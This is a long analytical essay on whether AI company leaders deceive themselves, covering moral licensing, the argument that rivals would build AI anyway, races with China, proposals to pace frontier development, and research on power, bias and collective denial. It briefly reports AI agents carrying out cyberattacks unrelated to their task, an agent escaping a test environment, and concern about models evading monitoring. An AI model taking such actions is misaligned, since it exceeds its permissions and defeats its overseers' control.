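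Nealon, of the University of California, Riverside, describes a 2013 paper by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong. It found that firms that had behaved responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards, especially if the chief executive tried to project a moral image. This finding may not apply directly to AI companies, because a chief executive who talks about morality also attracts reporters, who may uncover misconduct that would have gone unnoticed at other firms.

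### Missions, safety research and pledges as credentials

No study appears to have tested moral licensing in AI developers. The closest work is conceptual. *AI virtues* (2020), for example, discusses how people in the field might switch their moral concerns off and on, but does not measure whether good deeds lead them to do so. Any claim about moral licensing in AI companies is therefore an extrapolation from studies of students and temporary workers.

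A charitable founding mission is the most obvious candidate for a credential. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and one of its founders wrote in its early years about keeping the "moral high ground", so at least one person there valued a good name. A legal form such as Anthropic's public benefit corporation could also serve as a credential. If a company exists to benefit everyone, its staff and admirers can see almost any increase in its influence as good for everyone.

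The credentials account requires the past good deed to be similar in kind to the later claim to power, and safety research is closer to such a claim than pledges to give wealth away are. A team that has spent years studying how models deceive people may feel that its employer is obviously the right one to hold the most capable model. Pledges to give wealth away suggest that the founders are not motivated by money, but someone who doesn't care about money can still want control, and a founder who gives away shares may keep the voting rights.

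Past good deeds are real evidence about a company's motives. Their weight depends on how likely a company that wanted power for its own sake would be to do the same things. Such a company would fund safety research that also makes its product more reliable, so that research should change an observer's mind very little. It would be much less likely to delay a profitable release for months because of a test result, so a delay like that should count for more. People would be engaging in moral licensing if they gave the research as much weight as the delay, or let either one excuse a claim to power that it has no bearing on.

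Critics of the companies have credentials too. Resigning and giving up valuable equity is good evidence that a researcher is sincere, but not that the researcher's forecasts are accurate. An audience that admires the sacrifice may forgive a weak argument.

A good deed that comes before a claim to power did not necessarily cause it. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they were not racist. A company that already plans to ask for an exclusive government contract might similarly announce a safety program a month before asking. To an outsider this would look like licensing, even though the plan came before the good deed. The finding comes from the same literature as the effects that failed to replicate, so it deserves similar caution.

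### The opposite prediction

Older research predicts that one good deed leads to more. People learn what they are like partly by watching what they do, and after acting generously once, they try to stay that sort of person. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. Across 37 results in which a small request for help came before a larger one, they estimate a consistency effect of 0.44. They found a reliable licensing effect only when the second act was bad, such as cheating, and that effect fell from 0.25 to about zero after correction for missing studies.

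The analysis gave little support to either theory of licensing. Licensing appeared where the credits account says fear of hypocrisy should prevent it, and people were slightly more consistent where the credentials account predicts licensing. Both effects depended on which acts the researchers classified as ambiguous, and disappeared when they sorted the studies differently.

If past good deeds encourage consistency, an AI company's public commitments should constrain its later conduct. A company that lets an outside evaluator test one model should find it harder to refuse tests of the next. Some researchers have proposed that good deeds produce consistency when they require sacrifice and licensing when they don't, which would make a mission statement more dangerous than an expensive safety program. However, Donnelly and colleagues describe the conditions that separate the two effects as "not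 well-understood". A pledge to give away wealth is hard to classify in any case, because it costs the donor little until the money is given.

Researchers can test licensing against consistency by looking at commitments that limit a company's power, such as a promise to give outsiders a veto over certain releases. After such a promise, licensing predicts that the company will ask for more freedom elsewhere than it otherwise would have, while consistency predicts that it will accept further limits. Vague commitments don't allow this test, because a company that has promised to make AI benefit humanity can take more control and sincerely describe this as keeping its word.

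It is hard to know what a company would have done if it had not made a promise. Companies choose when to make promises, and those that make them may have been more careful to begin with. A credential whose timing the company did not control would help. For example, an independent body could score many AI firms on safety and give a public award to every firm above a fixed mark. Firms just above and just below the mark would be nearly alike, apart from the award. It would be evidence for moral licensing if the winners then lobbied harder than the firms just below the mark for exemptions from oversight, and for consistency if they volunteered for more oversight. There are too few frontier developers for a study of them alone, so the sample would have to include smaller firms.

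A company could run a quicker test on its own staff by reminding a random half of them of its safety record. It would then ask everyone, some anonymously and others in front of colleagues, whether the company should accept exclusive control of some powerful system. If the reminder raised approval only among those answering in front of colleagues, reputation would be the more likely explanation. If it raised approval just as much among those answering anonymously, the private version of licensing would be worth reconsidering.

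## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

People who think AI is dangerous but build it anyway often rely on the replacement argument, which holds that someone worse would build it if they didn't. A company can use this argument even if it has no record of good deeds.

Some people use the argument as little more than an excuse to take the money, on the grounds that the harm will happen whatever they do. AI developers usually have a more serious version in mind. Suppose several groups could build superintelligence, and none of them can stop the others by staying out. One group is more careful than the rest. It would test its models for longer, hold back any that tested badly, and tell governments the truth about the dangers. If that group abstains, the careless groups carry on, and the people most worried about the danger have no advanced models to study and little influence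 over the industry. They would have avoided building the technology themselves but made a disaster more likely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives roughly this reason for founding Anthropic. He thought a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company, partly by pushing rivals to copy its good practices. When a recruit joins because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

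### When joining reduces harm

Whether a company reduces harm by joining the race depends on five quantities:

- q is the chance that a rival builds the system if the company abstains.
- R is the expected harm if the rival builds it.
- S is the expected harm if the company builds it.
- s is the chance that the company displaces the rival by joining.
- A is the harm that one more competitor adds, for example by making everyone hurry.

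If the company abstains, the expected harm is qR. If it joins, there is a chance s that it displaces the rival, and the harm is then S. Otherwise the rival is where it was before, and the expected harm is still qR. The extra competition adds A in both cases, so the total for joining is sS + (1 − s)qR + A. That is lower than qR only if

s(qR − S) > A

Suppose that s = 0.3, R = 20 and A = 1, with harm on an arbitrary scale. The answer then depends on q and S:

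| q | S | s(qR − S) | Does joining reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1.2 | Yes, barely |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.6 | No |

Neither change alone reverses the answer, but the two together do. Nobody can check either number, because q describes what would happen if the company stayed out, and S is a forecast about a system nobody has built. A founder who is slightly too gloomy about the rivals and slightly too hopeful about the company could sincerely conclude that joining helps when it does harm.

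The company also has to be safer than its rival. If S equals R, then qR − S cannot be above zero, because q cannot be above 1, so joining can help only if the extra competition is itself good. Self-serving bias affects this kind of comparison. Two companies may each believe that the other would do twice as much harm, and at least one of them is wrong.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), put rough numbers on Anthropic's position. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. Measuring harm as the percentage chance of disaster gives an S of 20 and an R of 40. With s still at 0.3 and q at 0.9, the left side is 4.8, so Anthropic's presence helps only if it adds less than 4.8 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race. The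 comment doesn't estimate that added risk. Another commenter guessed that Amodei would put S below 1 if Anthropic got there first with him in charge, which would raise the left side to at least 10.5.

People disagree even about whether A is positive. If Amodei is right that a careful company improves its rivals, that influence lowers A and could make it negative. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives a different reason to favor more competitors, which is that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But Amodei also concedes that a company sets a more influential example when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

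Every company that joins also raises q for all the others. Suppose each rival independently has a 30% chance of building the system. With four rivals, q, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 76%. A cautious group with S = 12, and the other values as in the table, gets 0.96 on the left side and should stay out. If a fifth rival appears, q rises to 83% and the left side rises to 1.39, so the same group should join. It then counts as another rival in the next group's calculation. Each group could reason correctly about its own choice, and together they could still leave the world in more danger than if none had joined.

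### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested the simpler claim that someone else would do the same harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if any member agreed. Participants in groups were significantly more likely to agree.

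When any one member of a group can cause a harm, a single refusal rarely prevents it. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which 45.9% of people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10. If seven other group members each had that chance of agreeing, all seven would refuse only about 1.4% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues set up markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so someone who refused to trade could usually reduce the total number of trades. A second market let each person trade three units but was scaled up to match, so refusing still made a difference. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market, so refusing only left the profit to someone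 else.

The researchers then measured how many participants tried to make trades that would earn a tiny profit but do comparatively large damage to the donations. The share was 16% in the one-unit market, 32% in the scaled-up market and 83% in the market where anyone could replace anyone else. Trading in that last market was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would do.

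A few unscrupulous traders could have produced that result by making most of the trades. To test this, the researchers ran the same kind of market with only people whose earlier choices had placed them near the middle in concern for the donations, and told them so. The participants traded just as selfishly, which suggests that the replacement argument explains the result better than a selection effect does.

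Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets. So the possibility of being replaced changed what they did much more than what they thought was acceptable, which looks less like rationalization than like breaking a norm they still held. Participants who thought others would replace them also traded more, but someone who wants to trade has a motive to believe that refusing is futile.

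After trading, participants did become less accurate in one belief, underestimating how much the others had cared about the donations at the start. They had seen ordinary people behave selfishly in a market that encouraged it, and apparently concluded that those people were selfish. Researchers at competing AI companies could make the same mistake about each other. Those at each company would see the others hurry, attribute it to recklessness, and set R too high, while knowing that they themselves were hurrying only because of the competition.

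A clear social norm against an action may weaken the excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will". Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use this excuse to justify selfish acts, and their results across a series of experiments are consistent with such a norm limiting its effect. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, they had claimed more firmly that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the act as immoral, but that without a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. The more cautious published wording is safer to rely on, especially as participants in Ziegler and colleagues' markets disapproved of trading but traded anyway. Their disapproval may have been too mild to count as a clear norm, or strong competition may override one.

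AI companies have no settled norm about who may build a superintelligence, or whether anyone may, so on either reading the excuse should be easy to use. But the experiments don't test AI developers' main claim, which is that they would build it more responsibly than whoever would build it instead. A cancelled vaccine donation is equally bad whoever cancels it, so no trader could make a similar claim. The experiments give good evidence that people act on the excuse when it is available, but much less evidence on whether people exaggerate how bad their replacements would be, apart from the pessimistic guesses after trading.

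### New companies to counter the old ones

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get startup-like pay if it worked. He said the project would support regulation. OpenAI launched that December.

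In his email, Altman treats q as close to 1 and assumes that Google would be worse. He does not mention A, the possibility that a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry. He was writing a few lines to a possible backer who already worried about Google, so the omission proves little about what he had thought through. Still, one of the best-known early statements of the argument in AI left out the main risk of acting on it.

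Wartime scientists had reasoned similarly about enemies who might build a weapon first. Among AI companies, the rival was often a former employer or partner. Within two years of OpenAI's launch, its founders were arguing about which of them should control it. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Altman had predicted that others would build advanced AI, and his own company helped make that happen by training some of its future rivals and showing investors that the business could work.

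This pattern can arise without motivated reasoning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when many people can each take an action alone, the one who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value. If ten groups should all stay out, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should join, there is a 65% chance that at least one joins. The groups that correctly stay out have no laboratory or public profile, so the founders people hear from are disproportionately those who rated themselves most favorably.

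### The race with China

Among possible rivals, AI developers now mention states most prominently. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic makes the same case in a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI.

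This is a strong use of the argument. China has capable AI companies, so q is high, and it is reasonable to expect that a government with extensive surveillance and no competitive elections would do more harm with superintelligence than an elected one. However, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei's position, lists dangers he has described himself, including governments and corporations that use AI-generated propaganda to manipulate people. A democracy's government or companies could do that too, so its S is well above zero.

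Companies also sometimes use the argument to justify more than it supports. It is a reason for some developer in a democracy to stay ahead of China, but not for Anthropic to beat OpenAI or the reverse. It also doesn't clearly favor speed. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it, and a larger lead leaves more time to be careful. American progress can also help Chinese companies, which may steal American models or train their own on the outputs of those models, a technique called distillation. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI became more willing to slow down partly because they had made distillation harder.

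According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies in January 2026 as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he called this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. Someone protecting a flattering belief would be less likely to write that. But ranking authoritarian governments first can still make the risk from AI companies seem worth accepting to keep those governments from gaining the same power.

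### What staying in the race comes to justify

In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, Anthropic said publicly that democracies needed to keep the lead in AI. That July, WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and expected people to call it hypocritical, but wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He argued that the region had a huge amount of capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

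The argument was a reason to start a company in 2021, but by 2025 Amodei was treating the need to stay at the frontier as a premise and using it to justify something he would have preferred to avoid. In the formula, the money keeps s from falling, since a company that falls behind displaces nobody. But the same reasoning supports matching almost any concession a rival has made. Amodei did set a limit. He distinguished purely financial investment from large training clusters in the Gulf, which he still opposed because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain.

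The message is frank about the downsides, and its reasoning resembles what Amodei says in public. This makes it less likely that he was lying, but it doesn't show whether his belief is accurate or just convenient. A chief executive writing to a large staff may also expect the message to leak.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment on similar grounds. In its scaling policy, first released in September 2023, the company had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures for them. It now argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. According to TIME, the new version of the policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic thinks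 that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so the case against pausing alone was available then. The company could fairly reply that it had hoped other developers or governments would adopt similar rules, and that it lowered its expectations when few did. That would be an honest update to q. But a promise to stop matters most when rivals have not stopped, because that is when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. If a company will withdraw the promise in that situation, it has only offered to stop if everyone else does.

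### Offers to slow down together

In 2026 the companies began to make that offer openly. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His reasons for the timing were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported outside auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global standards and listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

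On November 30, Amodei outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

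These offers are some evidence that the replacement argument was sincere. Someone who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should want a deal in which everyone holds back, while someone who needs an excuse has a reason to avoid the subject, because a successful deal would take the excuse away. The offers are weaker evidence if they would also appeal to a company that only wanted to stay ahead.

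Several critics think a coordinated slowdown would be very attractive to leading AI companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that the call may be sincere but argues that the extra time would also be strategically useful to the companies. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also offers a commercial explanation. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without costing them their commercial advantage or the United States its lead, and a limit of that kind would slow everyone and leave Anthropic in front.

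However, a commercial motive can explain almost any position. A leading company benefits if companies keep their relative positions, and a trailing company benefits if the leader slows down. A company that refused to slow down would also look greedy. A company's choice is therefore weak evidence that it had a commercial motive.

rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, goes further and recommends ignoring whatever the companies say about risk. Heads of the leading companies signed a public warning in 2023 and then sped up, and companies released more capable models even after the September essay. But a sincere believer in the replacement argument would do the same, asking everyone to slow down while continuing to race until they agreed. Racing therefore can't settle whether the belief is sincere.

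Amodei says he did not call for a slowdown in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence. This is plausible, since many of the failures that researchers now study did not exist in 2023. But his argument also implies that slowing down became worthwhile at about the time Anthropic took the lead. That coincidence is a reason to ask for evidence from people with no stake in the answer, such as academic researchers who can say which safety questions the 2023 models could have helped with.

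Steps that a company takes alone are better evidence than offers, because the company gives something up even if nobody else follows. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related work. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", though it did so after an agent escaped from a test environment.

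Outsiders cannot easily check those costs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of initial training and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be disastrous for the business, but a one-day rise can have many causes.

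Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this commitment hopelessly small. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver should stop. Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step. If he is sincere about what he wants from a shared deal, he should be willing to lengthen it considerably once rivals adopt the same rule.

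### What a shared limit would require

The first requirement is a measure that companies cannot easily get around. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. Both measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the proposal a week before Altman and Brockman built on it.

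Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also explained that loss would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

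Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. He also wants to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

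A company has an interest in which measure its rivals adopt, and people tend to prefer standards that favor them. But Kaplan's objections would be just as good if a rival had made them, and his examples can be checked. He also says, awkwardly for Anthropic, that the company has evidence that flaws in training environments of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

A measure also needs a threshold, someone to check it and a consequence for breaking it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman supplied none of these. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) says that they also did not mention government involvement, whereas Amodei wants laws and mandatory testing. Governments would probably have to take part, because competition law restricts agreements between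 rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

More specific plans already exist. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too, and everyone would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. A company that endorsed such a scheme would be agreeing to pause work because of a rival's failed test, a much firmer commitment than agreeing that limits would be good.

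A deal that worked would also weaken each company's reason for being in the race. In the first row of the table, q was 0.9 and joining reduced harm. If a pact cut q to 0.5, the left side would fall to zero, and displacing someone worse would no longer be a reason to compete. A company might have other reasons, such as the medical benefits that Amodei hopes for, but it would have to defend its power on those grounds.

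China would be the hardest partner to include. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. He wants both because an agreement might fail, and the controls would then preserve the American lead. A Chinese developer could still see the combination as a request to stay behind, and could justify its own work by arguing that a more dangerous American company would build the same systems anyway.

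## How power and company membership affect self-trust

People at a frontier developer may believe that they can be trusted with great power and would give it up when they should. Believing they would give it up means predicting what the company's leaders will want after years of holding power, when some may have left and the others may have changed. In 2017, some of OpenAI's founders feared that a leader who sincerely did not want control then might later keep it.

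### What power does to those who hold it

In 1972 David Kipnis published an experiment in which 28 business students managed workers on a simulated task. Half of the students could raise pay, cut it or transfer workers, while the others could only persuade. MacLellan (2013) summarizes the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. The students with extra powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. They rated their workers lower than the other students did, and those who intervened more often tended to give lower ratings. Students without the powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation.

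Some of this may be a reasonable inference from poor evidence. A manager who has just offered someone a raise can't easily tell whether that person would have worked hard without it. Likewise, if the leaders of an AI company make all the important decisions about a technology, they rarely see whether anyone else would have made them well, so handing over control may look riskier to them than it is.

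Kipnis's study was very small, though. About 35% of the students with extra powers wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others, which works out at 5 of 14 and 11 of 14. If power had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 20. None of the specialists MacLellan asked in 2013 knew of a published replication. MacLellan's own pilot study, which had only seven participants, found no clear difference in how the two kinds of manager rated their workers.

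A larger pair of experiments had results consistent with Kipnis's. According to CU Boulder (2013), its researchers randomly gave about 300 students more or less power, for instance by making them a manager or an assistant in a mock hiring task, and those with more power dehumanized other people more. One of the researchers explained that because power was assigned at random, the results reflect power itself rather than the sort of people who want it.

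In many other experiments in this field, researchers asked participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, instead of giving them any, and then looked for effects on an unrelated task. Galinsky and colleagues used this method in 2006 to argue that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. In one of their experiments, participants drew a letter E on their foreheads, and those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

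This result has not held up well. Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated one of the experiments from the 2006 paper with 2,969 people. The effect fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.03, and the margin of error makes an effect above 0.10 unlikely. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead task in person and online and also found no clear effect, though their estimate was much less precise. Lammers and colleagues defend the recall method, arguing that its effect depends on how easily people can remember having power, so it may fail in some groups. That could explain a few failures, but it is less convincing for *Many Labs 3*, which found a significant effect in only one of about 20 samples.

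Doubts about the method also apply to other findings. *Illusory control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2009) reported three experiments in which people who felt powerful thought they could control outcomes beyond their reach. Such an illusion would be dangerous in someone deciding whether a superintelligence will stay under control. But two of the experiments had people recall experiences of power, and the third assigned them to play managers or subordinates, so this is a weak basis for saying that AI executives have the illusion.

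*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported that people with power are stricter with others than with themselves. In one experiment, 42 students played prime ministers or civil servants and then rated how acceptable it was to speed when late for an appointment. Prime ministers who rated their own speeding gave it an average of 7.63 out of 9, while those who rated someone else's gave it 6.33. Civil servants rated the two about equally. In another experiment, people who recalled having power they felt they had no right to were stricter with themselves than with others. University investigators later found that Stapel had fabricated data in dozens of papers. That does not prove these results false, but they need independent replication before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, the people most at risk of this double standard are those who feel entitled to their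 power, and a noble mission makes it easier to feel entitled.

A promise to give up power "when we should" is also weak because the person who makes it can later change the standard. The forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes a laboratory study by Rustichini and Villeval (2012), which found that people adjust their moral principles to fit their actions as much as they do the reverse. For example, a founder might promise to hand control to governments once governments understand AI well enough, then decide each year, perhaps correctly, that they still don't.

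Sturm and Antonakis (2014) note in their review, *Interpersonal Power*, that the consequences of power are not predictably negative. MacLellan describes a study in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges gave their partners more of the work, while those who felt responsible for other people took more of it themselves. So power may mostly amplify the goals people already have. That would be good news for a founder with good goals, but the founder still has to judge whether their own goals are good.

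### The bias blind spot

People tend to be poor judges of their own fairness. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that students thought they were less prone than other people to several common biases. In one of their studies, most students rated themselves better than average on desirable traits. The researchers then told them that people tend to do this, and asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

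Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated this finding when they repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in total. Participants rated themselves less biased than others by one standard deviation. The bias blind spot is therefore much better supported than the claims about power and perspective-taking.

Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but look for it in others by watching what they do. People usually can't detect motivated reasoning by examining their thoughts, so they find none and feel reassured. An AI executive who has thought hard about whether they want power for the wrong reasons, and found no sign of it, has therefore learned less than they think. The same is true of a critic who has checked their own thoughts for envy of the AI companies and found none. Some people are less biased than average, but the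 experiments can't identify them.

Experience may not correct the problem either. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) cites Choi and Lou's study of mutual fund managers. Managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, as if they had become more confident in their skill, but they did not become more cautious after a year of trailing the market. If leaders of AI companies react to their own records in this way, their trust in themselves will rise with each success but not fall after failures.

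### Distrusting the conclusion that one should take power

In a series of essays in 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who conclude they should seize power for the common good have a special reason to doubt themselves. In the past, people who took power often had more surviving children, whether or not they served the group. Evolution would therefore have favored people who sincerely believed they should rule for everyone's benefit and later found reasons to benefit themselves. If so, people will often feel sure that they should take power when they shouldn't. Yudkowsky concluded that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when breaking it seems likely to help.

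Suppose that taking power would be for the best in 10% of the cases that tempt someone, and that the person recognizes 90% of those. If the person also wrongly approves 10% of the bad cases, half of all approvals are correct. If a wish for power raises that 10% to 50%, only 17% of approvals are correct, though the person feels equally sure. The evolutionary story is speculative, but the calculation assumes only a tendency to approve bad cases too often, which the experiments on self-serving judgments make plausible.

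The best reply to a rule like Yudkowsky's is a form of the replacement argument, which is that the rule restrains only the people who accept it, so power would go to people who never worry about being corrupted. His rule also concerns seizing power by cheating, and a founder who raises money and sells a product hasn't broken any rules.

The reply is a strong defense of building a powerful company. It gives much less support to a founder who wants to keep the final say, because a founder can compete with reckless rivals and still let someone else decide when the company has too much power. Anyone who accepts both the argument and the reply has reason to hand over that decision early, before there is much power to give up.

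### How denial spreads among colleagues

The economist Bénabou built a mathematical model of how an organization can ignore a warning. In his model, everyone working on a joint project receives the same bad news about it. Each person can accept the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. Carrying on makes the eventual loss worse, but the person feels hopeful in the meantime.

The temptation to deny bad news about a project depends on what colleagues do. If they accept the news and stop, the project will do little damage, and the truth is fairly easy to bear. If they carry on, most of the damage will happen whatever one person believes, so accepting the truth mainly adds dread.

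An example using Bénabou's equations and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose everyone starts out 80% sure that the project is sound. If they all carry on, each person gains 2 from a sound project or loses 2 from a flawed one. A fifth of each person's result depends on their own decision and the rest on their colleagues'. Carrying on takes effort worth 0.2, and hope or dread counts for a quarter as much as the result itself. Then the bad news arrives, and the project is in fact flawed.

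| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| The person faces the news | 0 | −2.0 |
| The person denies it | −0.1 | −1.9 |

When colleagues deny the news, a person who faces it loses 1.6 through the colleagues' mistakes and 0.4 through dread, a total of 2. A person who joins in the denial loses 2, plus 0.2 in effort, but gains 0.3 in hope, for a net loss of 1.9. When colleagues face the news, a person who denies it loses 0.6 and gains only 0.5 in hope. In both cases, a person does slightly better by doing what everyone else does. A company can therefore settle into either state, even though its staff are far better off when they all face the news.

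Denial spreads in this way only if colleagues' mistakes do harm. On a project that is worth pursuing even in bad times, colleagues' excess optimism helps everyone, which makes the bad news less bad and easier to accept. Bénabou suggests that the same "can-do" spirit can therefore help a young company and endanger it later, when the stakes are higher. Leaders affect their staff more than the reverse, so both realism and denial tend to spread from leaders down.

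Employees paid in company shares depend more on one another's decisions, which makes collective denial more likely in Bénabou's model. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most kept it until the company collapsed. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Bénabou also cites research showing that managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than lawyers and financial analysts in other fields. These people lost their own money, which suggests they believed what they were telling others.

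All of these examples come from disasters. Many companies whose employees own a lot of stock do well, but people rarely write case studies of their optimism. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

In Bénabou's model, the ventures most prone to denial use new and complex technology that usually succeeds but has a small chance of disaster, and the people in them have few ways out. Frontier AI fits the description of the technology well, but the lack of exits fits less well, since a researcher who loses faith in one AI company can usually find a job at another. Changing jobs would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe, but people outside the companies couldn't escape one either, so the model predicts that they will also be tempted to deny the risk. Bénabou counts professional reputation among the things that tie people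 to a venture, and that applies equally to campaigners whose reputations depend on a single forecast of doom.

### Responsibility that nobody holds

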